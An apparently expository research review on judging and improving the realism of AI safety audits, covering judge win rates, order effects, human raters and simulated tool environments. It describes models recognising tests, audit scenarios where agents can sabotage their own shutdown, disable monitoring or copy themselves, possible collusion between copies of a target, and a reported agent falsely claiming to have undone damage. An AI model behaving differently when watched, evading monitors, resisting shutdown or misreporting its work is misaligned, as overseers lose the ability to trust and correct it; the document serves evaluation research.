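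Kissane and colleagues therefore used two sets of real transcripts. The first contained 25 of Kissane's own Claude Code sessions. The second contained 10 coding sessions and 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. Ten of the WildChat conversations involved harmful requests, and the other ten had users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The team also tried hiding one audit among many real transcripts, but the judge appeared to look for the transcript that differed most from the rest. For example, it mentioned that the audit was longer than the others in the sample, which is weak evidence that a conversation is a test.

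An alternative is to show the judge one transcript and ask for a realism rating from 0 to 10. When Kissane and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratings clustered near the extremes, and the judge sometimes confidently classified a real coding session as a test. The win rate varied more smoothly between audits, which makes it easier to see whether a small change has helped. Some of this smoothness comes from averaging, since each win rate combines 25 or more verdicts and each rating is a single verdict.

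Another option is to count how often the target says it is being tested. This produces few false alarms in real use. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests from WildChat, the models voiced suspicion in only about 1% of responses. But the count misses unvoiced suspicion. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* therefore treats it as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and the win rate as closer to an upper bound. The two were far apart for GPT-5.5, which very rarely voiced suspicion during standard Petri audits but identified the audit about 99% of the time when asked to compare those audits with real transcripts. Identifying a test when asked doesn't prove that the model had noticed it during the audit, so its actual awareness could be anywhere between the two rates.

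Audits scored as more realistic on all three measures when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. Agreement on one large improvement is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that any of the measures can be trusted on a single transcript.

The measures also depend on the judge. *Improving Evaluation Realism* compared candidate judges of spoken suspicion against a researcher's hand ratings of 65 transcripts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.82 for Claude Opus 5 when it scored only this quality, and 0.16 for GPT-5.4 when it scored all forty of Petri's qualities at once. The paper did not check the win rate against human judgments in this way.

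Win rates vary even more between judges. In one experiment in the same paper, each target judged its own audits. The standard audits scored 66% with Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7, so Haiku 4.5 rated them more realistic than real conversations. The three targets had different audits, but in a small test by Kissane and colleagues, changing the target made little difference when the judge stayed the same. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to the judges. A win rate of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing the judge, and an audit that passes with one model may fail with a newer one.

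### Real conversations that look like tests

The most serious weakness of these validators is that they mistake some real transcripts for tests, especially harmful or unusual ones. Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example. It was most likely to mistake real harmful requests for tests, followed by conversations with vulnerable users and then coding sessions.

The judge's written reasoning helps explain the pattern. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* compares the reasons the judge gave when it correctly spotted an audit with those it gave when it wrongly picked a real conversation. In correct verdicts, it often mentioned harmful content and a neat storyline, and sometimes odd user behavior, whereas in wrong verdicts it still often mentioned harm but rarely the other two. A neat storyline is therefore decent evidence of an audit, but harmful content is much weaker evidence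 because real users also make harmful requests.

A filter with this bias could look accurate overall while removing the cases that matter most. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 real sessions involve something harmful or bizarre, and that the filter accepts 95% of the ordinary sessions but only 40% of those 100. It would accept 9,445 sessions, or about 94% of the total, but discard 60 of the 100 in which a serious failure was most likely.

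The same thing can happen with audits. In one audit by Kissane and colleagues, the target learns that a newer model will soon replace it and has a chance to sabotage the shutdown. Against the mixed set of real transcripts, the audit's win rate was near 0%, even with real system prompts and tools. A more detailed and plausible version without those resources reached 15%. If a developer had required a win rate of 20%, neither version would have passed on average, even though companies do replace their models and how an agent reacts to being replaced is an important safety question.

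A developer can reduce the problem by setting a separate threshold for each kind of situation. For instance, they could collect real harmful conversations, choose a threshold that 95% of them pass, and apply it only to audits with harmful content. This requires many such conversations, and the sets used so far are small. Using a different judge may also help, since the bias was weaker in Gemini 3 Pro.

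*EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a larger test of how well models classify transcripts, with 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. A fair comparison is difficult to build, and here most of the chat transcripts (315 of 503) come from evaluations, while most of the agent transcripts (145 of 243) come from deployment. A model that labeled every chat transcript as evaluation and every agent transcript as deployment would be right 62% of the time without reading any of them, compared with 55% for labeling everything as evaluation. Results on such a collection are easier to interpret when reported separately for chat and agent transcripts.

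Using a validator's objections to repair an audit is safer than using them to discard it. If the validator points out that a tool result contradicts an earlier one, someone can correct the result and run the audit again. If its only objection is that the request is harmful, there may be nothing to repair.

### The order of the transcripts

The win rate can also depend on which transcript in a pair comes first. In March and April 2026, Menon generated ten audits with Petri as part of a mentoring program for alignment research. Five tested whether the target would resist a shutdown, and five tested whether it would tamper with monitoring. Two judges compared each audit with ten real technical conversations from WildChat, three times in each order. They also rated each transcript on its own from 0 to 10.

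| Judge | Rise in win rate when the audit came second | Win rate averaged over both orders | Win rate implied by the separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 to 43 points | 28% to 45% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 to 9 points | 4.4% to 7% | 0% |

Both judges rated a transcript more realistic when it came second. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one audit "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but that it "reflects a genuine research implementation with standard engineering practices" when it came second.

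Menon recommends balancing the order, as the experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism* did. This stops an audit from gaining an unfair advantage, but position still affects the score. Suppose a judge ignores content in 40% of pairs and calls the second transcript real, but gets every other pair right. The audit wins 40% of pairs when it comes second and none when it comes first, so its balanced win rate is 20%, even though the judge never mistook it for real based on its content. A judge that always chose the second transcript would give every audit 50%, the same score a perfect audit would get.

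Under this simple model, position accounts for 15 to 22 points of Sonnet 4.5's win rates, so something else must also have contributed. Position accounts for at least half of Opus 4.5's win rates, which are much lower. A large difference between the two orders therefore suggests that the balanced figure is too high.

Another problem is that the last column of the table conflicts with the judges' ratings of individual transcripts. In those ratings, no audit scored higher on average than any real conversation, so the audits should have lost every comparison. It isn't clear which result to believe. A target in an audit sees only its own conversation, so its position is closer to that of a judge rating one transcript than a judge comparing several. But Kissane and colleagues found that real sessions can also be judged unrealistic when they are rated one at a time.

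The study is small. The 300 comparisons for each scenario reuse five audits and ten real conversations, and both judges come from one company. Menon also shortened the judge's instructions, removing the statement that one transcript was designed to test the assistant. However, the order effect recurred for Sonnet 4.5 with audits built from real system prompts, tools and code. The effect is fairly well supported for that judge, but its size for other judges and subjects is unknown.

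Comparisons can also produce rankings that contradict each other. *Improving Evaluation Realism* compared standard Petri audits with audits that ran the target inside a real coding tool, both recreating the same ordinary tasks. The standard audits did slightly better against the original sessions (15.8% versus 13.6%), but the audits with the real tool won 59% of direct comparisons between the two. In 13 of 250 comparisons, the standard audit did better against the real session but lost to the other audit in both presentation orders. In all 13, the standard audit had beaten the real session in one order and lost in the other, as a position effect would produce, so order may explain some of the contradictions.

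### Refining an audit with the target's criticism

A validator can also help write the audit. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* introduced *critique refinement*, which uses a second copy of the target to improve the auditor's drafts. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result. The copy suggests how to make the draft look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the more realistic version and compares the next revision with it.

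In the main version, the auditor starts with four drafts and revises each one twice. The winning version of each draft then enters a knockout, and the target receives only the final winner. Each turn of the audit takes 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons. An audit costs an estimated 18 to 29 times as much as usual. For Sonnet 4.6, the cost rises from about $1 to $19.

Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 10% to 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 14% to 23%. The gains were smaller for Opus 4.8 (2% to 7%) and GPT-5.5 (1% to 6%). Even the best result is well below 50%, so the models could still usually spot the audit. Most of the improvement came from criticism. With 16 rounds of revision on a single draft, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 reached 34%, but extra drafts without criticism hardly raised it. A critique can point to a specific flaw for the auditor to remove, while a new draft may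 repeat the flaw.

The revisions also make audits stray from what they are supposed to test. A judge's score (0 to 1) for how well the audit followed its seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 when GPT-5.5 was the target, and fell less for the other targets. GPT-5.5's critiques appear to be the cause, because the score recovered in a small trial where Opus 4.8 wrote them instead. About 49% of Opus 4.8's critiques mentioned the seed's specific goal, compared with 9% of GPT-5.5's.

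The critic can be biased against harmful content. Without the seed instruction, it tends to rate any adversarial request as unrealistic and steer the auditor towards bland conversation. The researchers therefore included the seed instruction in the critic's input and instructed the critic not to advise against following it. Realism still improved on seeds where the audit stayed on its subject, so the gains didn't come only from abandoning the test.

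The same model criticizes the drafts, chooses between them, and calculates the win rate, so the process may favor drafts that suit that model's peculiarities. The win rate would then rise even if the audits became no more realistic. The image search guided by DeepKNN had the same problem.

To test for this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. Refined audits still beat ordinary ones under both judges, though by varying amounts. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities, but the two models could have some peculiarities in common because both learned from large amounts of similar text.

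Some human evidence supports this. One researcher rated how clearly the target voiced suspicion, mostly without knowing which audits were refined. The refined audit was rated lower for suspicion in 31 of 52 matched pairs and higher in 4. The researcher read only transcripts that at least one judge model had flagged, and the ratings measure voiced suspicion, not overall realism.

Using the same real transcripts for selection and measurement can also inflate the win rate. The earlier comparison with extra branches avoided this by holding some real transcripts back. Sonnet 4.6's most realistic branches had an average win rate of 25.8% on the comparisons used to select them, but about 18% on the held-back transcripts. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, so the apparent gain was almost entirely luck. A developer who selects audits by win rate should keep some real transcripts aside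 for the final measurement.

Critique refinement also lets the target model influence its own test. To pass, the model could recommend wording that another copy of itself would recognize as a signal. The researchers saw no sign of such collusion but didn't investigate it, because they expect it to be discoverable in current and near-future models. Using a different model as critic and selector would make collusion harder, but that model might miss flaws that the target would detect.

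## Human raters as validators

Researchers almost always check automated validators against human judgments. For images, this follows from the definition of validity, since an image is valid if a human expert can confidently label it. But how much weight a human judgment deserves depends on the question, who answers it, and what the researchers do when two raters disagree.

### How a rating study works

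Riccio and Tonella used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to recruit the pairs of workers who judged their images. They accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks. Each survey mixed images from all the generators and included an attention check, an image with an obvious answer. The researchers kept only the surveys of workers who answered the check correctly.

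An attention check mainly catches people who answer at random. Someone who picks randomly from eleven options (the ten digits and "Not a handwritten digit") has about a 9% chance of passing one check and less than a 1% chance of passing two. A worker who reads the easy images properly but rushes the hard ones will still pass both.

The list of answers can also influence the result. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Riccio and Tonella offered only the expected class ("pizza"), the class the classifier had chosen, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects". Seeing "pizza" in the list could lead a worker to recognize pizza in a cheese-like texture. Maryam and colleagues reduced this influence by listing the expected class with the eight classes their classifier predicted most often.

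### "Which digit is this?" and "Could this happen?"

Raters' answers to "Which digit is this, or is it none?" show whether an image is valid and still has its original label, but not whether anyone would ever encounter such an image.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues asked their volunteers this question about digits, but their question about road images combined realism with validity, and the two can conflict. A photo taken in thick fog is realistic, but nobody could steer by it. An image of a clear road with small black rectangles scattered over it is easy to steer by, but an ordinary camera wouldn't produce it.

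The volunteers accepted all 100 road images with black rectangles, so they seem to have answered the part of the question about steering and ignored the part about the camera. They rejected 20 of the 100 digits with the same alteration, perhaps because a small rectangle can hide part of a digit but not much of a road. A developer who read only the acceptance rates, 100% and 80%, might wrongly conclude that the road images were more realistic.

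Researchers studying simulated driving ask people about realism more directly. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) had 50 people experience generated driving tests in two simulators, partly through virtual-reality headsets. After seeing all the tests in a simulator, participants rated realism once, from 1 to 5, and explained their rating. The ratings therefore can't identify which individual tests were unrealistic. Perceived realism also varied with participants' age.

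*From Particles to Perils* (2026) used a narrower question. Thirty experienced drivers watched 12 videos and answered "How realistic are the surrounding vehicles' trajectories in this video?" They had to explain any rating below neutral, and developers can use these explanations to decide what to fix.

High ratings are hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 30 licensed drivers gave generated scenarios an average of 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. The plausibility score could mean that the scenarios seem as plausible as real footage, or that these drivers rate almost everything highly. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), five raters scored real and synthetic road images separately for visual realism and physical plausibility, without knowing which images were real.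 The synthetic images scored slightly lower, so *CoLT-Drive* doesn't claim that they look as real as photographs.

### Disputed items

Riccio and Tonella's pairs of workers agreed about the validity of 93% to 99% of handwritten digits, depending on the generator, and 68% to 76% of house numbers. They agreed on every ImageNet picture from three of the four generators, but on only 50% of those from the fourth, Sinvad. That 50% is based on 20 pictures, so the true rate could be from about 30% to 70%.

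The researchers discarded images that the two workers disagreed on, which matters because it removed 24 of DeepJanus's 100 house-number images. Of the rest, both workers accepted 46 and both rejected 30.

| Rule for the 24 disputed images | Calculation | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 46 / 76 | 61% |
| Count them as invalid | 46 / 100 | 46% |
| Count them as valid | 70 / 100 | 70% |
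| Count every worker's verdict separately | 116 / 200 | 58% |
| Ask a third person to decide | between 46 / 100 and 70 / 100 | 46% to 70% |

Discarding images that raters disagree on always moves the share judged valid further from 50% than counting every verdict separately would. If each of 100 images has a 70% chance of being accepted by any given rater, two independent raters would both accept about 49, both reject about 9, and disagree on about 42. Discarding the 42 leaves 49 valid images out of 58, or 84%. Across all 500 house-number images in the study, individual workers accepted 73%, but the published figure, which leaves out disputed images, is 81%.

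Zhang, Keung and colleagues used a third rater instead. This gives every image a verdict, but researchers should also report the votes, because 2–1 verdicts are less reliable than unanimous ones. For *RideWay* (2026), a person independently labelled 75 agent runs that a panel had already judged. The person agreed with 93.4% of the panel's unanimous verdicts but only 11 of its 14 split ones (79%).

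Averaging raters' scores can also hide disagreement. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) had two annotators score written reasoning about driving scenes from 0 to 2, then averaged their scores without trying to settle disagreements. This keeps the difficult cases, but a 0 and a 2 give the same average as two 1s.

Discarding disputed items can also make an automated judge look better. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, two people labelled each of 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe, and they agreed on 128. The GPT-5.4 judge matched 85% of the agreed labels but only 78% of all individual labels. The first figure leaves out the hard cases. The second counts the judge as exactly half right on every disputed run, because it must agree with one person and disagree with the other, so neither figure is quite the judge's accuracy.

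Excluding disputed traces has little effect on the agreement rate when disputes are rare. *Hippo* (2026) excluded 6 of 200 agent traces and found that its judge agreed with people on 94.3% of the rest. If the judge had been wrong about all six, the rate would still have been 91.5%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who accept nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads what they are rating. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

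**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Before the agent ran, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* had two annotators rate 160 generated scenarios on whether they matched their risk category, were realistic, and had well-designed tools. An annotator's verdict was a pass if they gave the scenario at least 3 out of 5 on all three. The annotators agreed on 147 scenarios, or 91.9%, and 307 of their 320 verdicts were passes.

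That leaves 13 failing verdicts and 13 disagreements. Each disagreement contains exactly one failing verdict, so the annotators never agreed that a scenario was bad. If one annotator failed six scenarios and the other failed seven:

**chance agreement = (154/160 × 153/160) + (6/160 × 7/160) ≈ 0.922**

**κ = (0.919 − 0.922) / (1 − 0.922) ≈ −0.04**

If one annotator gave all 13 failing verdicts, kappa is 0. Every other split gives a kappa between these two values. The ratings provide no evidence that these annotators could recognise a bad scenario, though perhaps almost all the scenarios were good. The annotators also worked quickly, each spending two hours on the task, or 45 seconds per scenario.

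Kappa can be high even when raters pass almost every item. For *RSI-Prime* (2026), two annotators checked whether 400 records correctly identified decisions in source messages. They agreed on 99.5% of the records, with a kappa of 0.83. These figures imply that both rejected the same five or so records and disagreed on two, so they were evidently responding to the same faults.

When rejections are this rare, kappa depends on very few items. If both *ForesightSafety-SAGE* annotators had rejected just one of the scenarios they disagreed on, kappa would have risen from about −0.04 to 0.10. The counts of items that both raters accepted, both rejected, and split on are therefore more informative than percentage agreement or kappa alone.

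### Rating agent transcripts

People can agree well about what an agent did, especially when they judge one action at a time. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), an experienced annotator first removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space. Three people then labelled each of the remaining 2,264 actions as aligned with the task or as one of three kinds of misaligned action. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.84. Three experts who labelled 100 whole runs for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.78.

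Agreement was lower when people judged simulated users. For *VISTA* (2026), annotators rated users' messages for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal, and their average kappa was 0.45. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but judging whether a message sounds human leaves more room for personal taste than judging whether an agent did something off-task.

Instructions can leave raters less room for interpretation, but they can also introduce bias. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) includes its instructions for raters, who labeled each customer "Human", "Bot" or "Not Sure". The instructions suggest choosing "Bot" for messages that seem refined or flawless, and explain that humans may be vague, emotional or inconsistent. Raters who follow this advice will agree more often, but they will tend to mistake a careful, polite customer for a bot and a simulator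 with added typos for a person.

Two studies found that raters could barely distinguish simulated users from real ones. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 coding tasks from recorded sessions and had a language model play the original user. Four annotators compared real and simulated versions of the sessions and picked the one they thought had the real user. They picked the simulated version in 46% of 312 judgments, where guessing would give about 50%. The confidence interval is 40.5% to 51.6%, so the annotators may have been slightly able to tell the two apart.

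*PersonaForge* (2026) had raters label 64 transcripts as "real user" or "AI" after matching the transcripts' length and formatting. The raters were right 51.6% of the time, and their kappa was −0.04. This could mean the simulated users were convincing, or the raters weren't paying attention or didn't know what to look for. Adding some obviously fake transcripts would help separate these explanations, because attentive raters should catch them.

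Neither result shows that an entire audit would seem real. Wu and colleagues ran the agents on real code, whereas a standard Petri audit also simulates the tool results. The target may also detect things that people miss. As described above, GPT-5.5 identified standard Petri audits about 99% of the time when asked to compare them with real transcripts.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* also uses human ratings to choose between judge models. One author rated 65 transcripts by hand and skipped another seven in languages they couldn't assess. While rating, the author could see every judge's score and written reasons, with the judges' names removed. This makes it easier to find a single suspicious remark in a long transcript, but it also means the ratings aren't independent of the judges. A stronger model may write more persuasive reasons and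 pull the human rating towards its own score, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Nobody else rated the transcripts, so it's unknown how far a second person would have agreed.

### What raters can know

People are good at noticing when a text makes no sense or has the wrong label, but they also find fault with genuine material. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 participants each read five altered reviews mixed with five unaltered ones. They disagreed with the expected label, "positive" or "negative", for 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the unaltered ones. Only about 17 points of the attacks' apparent 28% failure rate can therefore be attributed to the alterations.

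The participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the genuine ones. A developer who discarded every review that looked suspicious to a reader would lose about a fifth of the genuine ones. The loss could be worse for agent failures, which are often strange. A rater might well reject a story in which an agent breaks a customer's system and falsely claims to have undone the change, but Al Hasan and Biswas found almost exactly that in a real bug report.

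Raters can't know how often something happens across all users. Suppose a situation arises in one coding session in 10,000. A developer who has had 2,000 sessions has about an 82% chance of never having seen it, and could sincerely call it implausible. But it would occur about 1,300 times in the 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions mentioned earlier. Asking 30 developers instead of one helps only a little if they all do similar work.

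Long transcripts are also hard to check because a rater has to remember what a file contained at step 12 to notice that it had changed for no reason by step 190. The two pairs of raters who labelled agent runs for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* had about 90 seconds per run if the pairs shared the work equally. Those runs had at most four turns, and the raters still disagreed about one in five. Nobody could properly read a 60-turn audit in that time.

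The best choice of rater depends on the question:

- *Crowd workers* can read digits and notice awkward prose, and they are cheap enough for several to judge each item. Most can't tell whether a database would really return a particular error message.
- *Domain experts* can judge such details. SmartInside AI needed its own experts to check whether damage to power equipment was still visible in altered photographs. But experts miss things too. Software developers had screened the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still stopped reporting scores on it after finding, as Wu and colleagues recount, that many remaining tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions or required unspecified behaviour.
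- *Staff who know the deployment* can say which tools the agent has, who writes its instructions, and what customers have complained about. They may also have a stake in dismissing an embarrassing failure as something no customer would ever trigger.

### Human judgment as the reference standard

Human judgment is most defensible as the standard for deciding whether an input is valid and what its label should be. If competent people can't tell what an image shows, there is no correct answer for a machine to find. Much the same is true of whether an agent overstepped its instructions, because the people who give instructions largely decide what the instructions mean.

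The case for using human raters is much weaker when the question is whether a situation could arise in deployment. That is a question of fact, and raters' opinions are only one source of evidence about it. Usage records are better where they exist. Similarly, the best way to find out whether a command would have produced a certain error is usually to run it.

A developer can therefore ask about each of the three conditions for a real failure separately, choosing whoever can best answer each question. For the coding agent that edits a forbidden test, staff can judge whether a customer might forbid edits to a test that no correct code can pass. An engineer can run the agent's commands on a real machine and compare the results with the auditor's. Reviewers who have seen neither answer can then decide whether the edit was wrong. A single question such as "Is this a realistic failure?" would combine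 all three, and a "no" wouldn't show which condition was not met.

Raters' answers are easier to interpret if they see real and generated transcripts unlabeled and in random order, because the rate at which they reject real transcripts provides a baseline for the rate at which they reject generated ones. The real transcripts should include harmful and bizarre sessions, so that raters can't succeed by treating anything dramatic as fake. A few deliberately broken transcripts, such as ones with contradictory tool results, would show whether raters catch important faults.

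It also helps to measure how much people differ from one another before treating a simulator's differences from people as errors. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), three separate groups of annotators played the customer in the same 165 tasks and then rated the agent. A simulated user can hardly be expected to match people more closely than these groups match each other, so their agreement serves as a ceiling.

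## Making the test environment match deployment

Raters can judge whether a simulated user sounds human, but an agent reads much more than the user's messages. A coding agent receives a system prompt and a list of tools with their exact parameters before it opens its first file. It then reads files, error messages and test results, and the user may later correct it. In a standard Petri audit, the auditor makes up all of this.

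Everything the auditor makes up also has to be consistent. When the agent runs the impossible test, the line number in the error message must match the file the agent opened ten steps earlier. If the agent changes that line, the next error must reflect the change. A real machine keeps these details consistent automatically, but a language model has to keep track of them, and small error rates add up. If each simulated tool result has a 1% chance of containing a noticeable contradiction, the chance of at least one is about 63% after 100 tool calls and 87% after 200. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that agents' sessions can involve hundreds of calls.

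A language model can hardly invent some outputs, such as a hash, which a program calculates from a file's exact contents. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave their auditor small tools for such cases. Their target, an OpenAI model, still found a bug in the invented code of a CAPTCHA page, where the code compared a true-or-false value with a piece of text.

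A plausible opening request therefore does little to make a long audit realistic. The prompt generator in *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* made opening messages more realistic, but not whole chat transcripts. It cut the share of cases in which the judge complained of unrealistic user behavior from 21% to 7%, but the neat storyline and the harmful subject still made the audits recognizable.

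### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

A developer can remove environment-driven cues, such as contradictory tool results, without changing what the evaluation measures, but the evaluation is often designed around task-driven cues. In the running example, removing the impossible test and the order to leave it alone would leave no behavior to observe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the two kinds of cue separately. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) started from logs of the institute's own Claude Code sessions. A language model summarized the task in each session, and an auditor simulated a new session with the same task. Because the tasks were the same, a model could only tell the real sessions from the simulated ones by relying on the environment.

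The team reconstructed Claude Code's tools and request pattern from its traffic and gave the auditor this imitation. Most of the models they tested then identified the simulated session less often than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the same auditor simulated tasks that gave the target a chance to sabotage safety research, every model tested judged the simulated sessions more test-like than real ones. The task was therefore much of what made these audits recognizable as tests.

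*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, a 2025 study, shows that task-driven cues can be hard to remove. In its scenarios, an agent learns that its company's management has a different goal from the one in its system prompt, and it can disable the monitoring that would stop it from pursuing the prompt's goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged each scenario and explained what looked artificial, and a language model then rewrote the scenario to fix those features. The study reports how often the judge gave each reason. The last column below follows from the test's purpose, which is to measure whether the agent disables the monitoring.

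| Cue | How often the judge cited it | Can a developer remove it and keep the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Later instructions contradict the system prompt | 97% | No, because the test is about this conflict |
| Explicit threats against the AI | 89% | Partly, by using milder pressure |
| Monitoring tools and suspicious technical details | 83% | Partly, since the agent needs a monitor to disable but the details can come from a real system |
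| Documents and emails embedded in the prompt | 74% | Yes, by letting the agent find them with its tools |
| A scenario with every element a perfect test would need | 31% | Yes, by adding unrelated work |

The judge put the probability that the original scenarios were tests at 0.90 to 0.98. Making them longer, softening the dilemma and adding typos lowered this only to between 0.80 and 0.90, whereas real prompts mostly scored between 0.10 and 0.35. Further rewriting changed the scenarios so much that they no longer worked as tests. The judge started to classify rewritten scenarios as real when the editor was allowed to drop the conflict between goals. These probabilities may overstate the judge's suspicion, because asking a model whether it is looking at a test hints that it is.

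A cue that comes from the task itself is sometimes acceptable. If deployment produces the same strange situation, the agent will be just as suspicious there, so the audit will still represent its behavior fairly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues make this point about any test whose tasks are distributed like real ones. The point applies less well to high-stakes tasks that models don't yet perform.

Auditors also add unrequested cues to the task itself. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave their auditor ordinary research tasks and told it to look for misalignment, it sometimes made the tasks objectionable. For example, it turned a project on improving a model's mathematics into one on training the model to solve students' homework, which some targets refused to do. The team removed the instruction to look for misalignment from these tasks. A refusal that depends on such a change is weak evidence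 of how the agent would treat the original task.

### Real prompts, tools and code

One remedy for an auditor that invents bad system prompts and code is to give it real ones. Kissane and colleagues filled a folder with system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual use, and added an index describing each item. Before an audit, the auditor reads the index, opens whatever looks relevant, and copies or adapts it. For the audit about a plotting library, the folder contained a real bug from the widely used library Matplotlib. The auditor still writes the results of the agent's commands, but it can base them on real files.

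On the five impossible-test scenarios, the average realism win rate (how often a judge mistakes the audit for the real transcript in a pair) rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Real system prompts and tools alone also produced a large gain. The gain was only slightly smaller with less relevant codebases, although the auditor was then more likely to ignore them and invent its own. The resources also made three harmless tasks, including fixing an ordinary failing test, more realistic, which suggests that the improvement came from the environment.

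For one scenario, Kissane and colleagues also examined why the judge had identified the audits. With the resources, the judge cited "too clean" transcripts much less often, but inconsistent tool results slightly more often. A real codebase is more complicated than an invented one, so the auditor has more details to keep consistent. Someone using this method to investigate a failure should therefore check the tool results just before the failure especially carefully.

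Adding the resources to the shutdown audit described earlier left its win rate near 0%. In the original scenario, the target works through small coding tasks until an alert announces the shutdown, and the script that will carry it out happens to be editable. Rewriting the scenario around a complex machine-learning project raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources as well raised it to 19.3%.

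The rewrite changed the story but kept the premise of an agent that can interfere with its own replacement. So a developer can often make a task more plausible while still testing the same behavior. But there is a limit, since 19.3% is still far from 50%.

### Running the target inside a real coding program

DISH, which runs Petri audits inside Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, goes further than copying a system prompt. These programs are *harnesses*, which connect a model to its tools and manage what it sees. DISH starts the real harness and intercepts the messages between it and the target. The harness supplies the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders it would normally insert, while the auditor supplies the user's messages and tool results.

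*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each. DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The other three targets gained only one or two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rate of voiced suspicion stayed roughly the same. Adding critique refinement, in which a copy of the target criticizes the auditor's drafts, gave the highest win rate for every target, though GPT-5.5's was only 9%. It also reduced voiced suspicion. For Claude Opus 4.7, the average suspicion score was 0.31 out of 1 with DISH alone and 0.01 with critique refinement added.

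Most of these scenarios involved high stakes, such as a chance for the agent to copy itself elsewhere, so cues from the tasks themselves may have kept the win rates low. To exclude those cues, the researchers re-created 50 ordinary Claude Code sessions from their opening messages and compared each with the original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither DISH nor critique refinement alone reached a win rate of 20%. The models could still identify the simulated session from its environment.

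This contrasts with AISI's near-chance result on ordinary coding tasks only months earlier. The two studies used different sessions and judge prompts, which may explain part of the difference. The later study also used newer models as judges. If those models are better at detecting simulations, a developer can't assume that an environment that passed as real with one generation of models will still do so with the next.

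### Simulating tools from recorded sessions

The most thorough fix for invented tool results is to run the agent's commands on a real machine. That works for a self-contained project, but many agents also read company databases, send messages and use online services. It is often impossible to rebuild these systems as they were during a past session, and connecting an unreleased model to the live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

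Williams and colleagues built a compromise for OpenAI's internal coding agents. Another language model simulates the tools, but it has four sources of information to draw on:

- *The original transcript.* If the new model makes a call that the old one also made, the simulator can return the recorded result, including temporary faults such as a lost connection.
- *The code as it was at the time.* The simulator has a copy of the project from the date of the session, with any unsaved extras, and can run commands in it that need no outside service.
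- *Past calls and responses.* A searchable database from other sessions shows what a given tool's answers normally look like.
- *Read-only services.* The simulator can look things up in real systems without being able to change them.

Suppose the target in the running example runs the impossible test. The simulator can execute the test in the copied project, so the failure message is real. If the target fixes the code correctly and the test still fails, the auditor's script didn't cause the failure.

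To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the start of a real session with two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the four sources and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Each source the researchers tested helped on its own.

The 49.5% isn't comparable with the 32.8% for reward-hacking audits. For the 49.5%, both endings followed the same real conversation and differed only in the last turn, so the judge had much less material to assess and no strange scenario to suggest a test. The researchers had also tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds. They strengthened the judge as they went, which makes the result more convincing, but a different judge might still detect flaws that this one missed.

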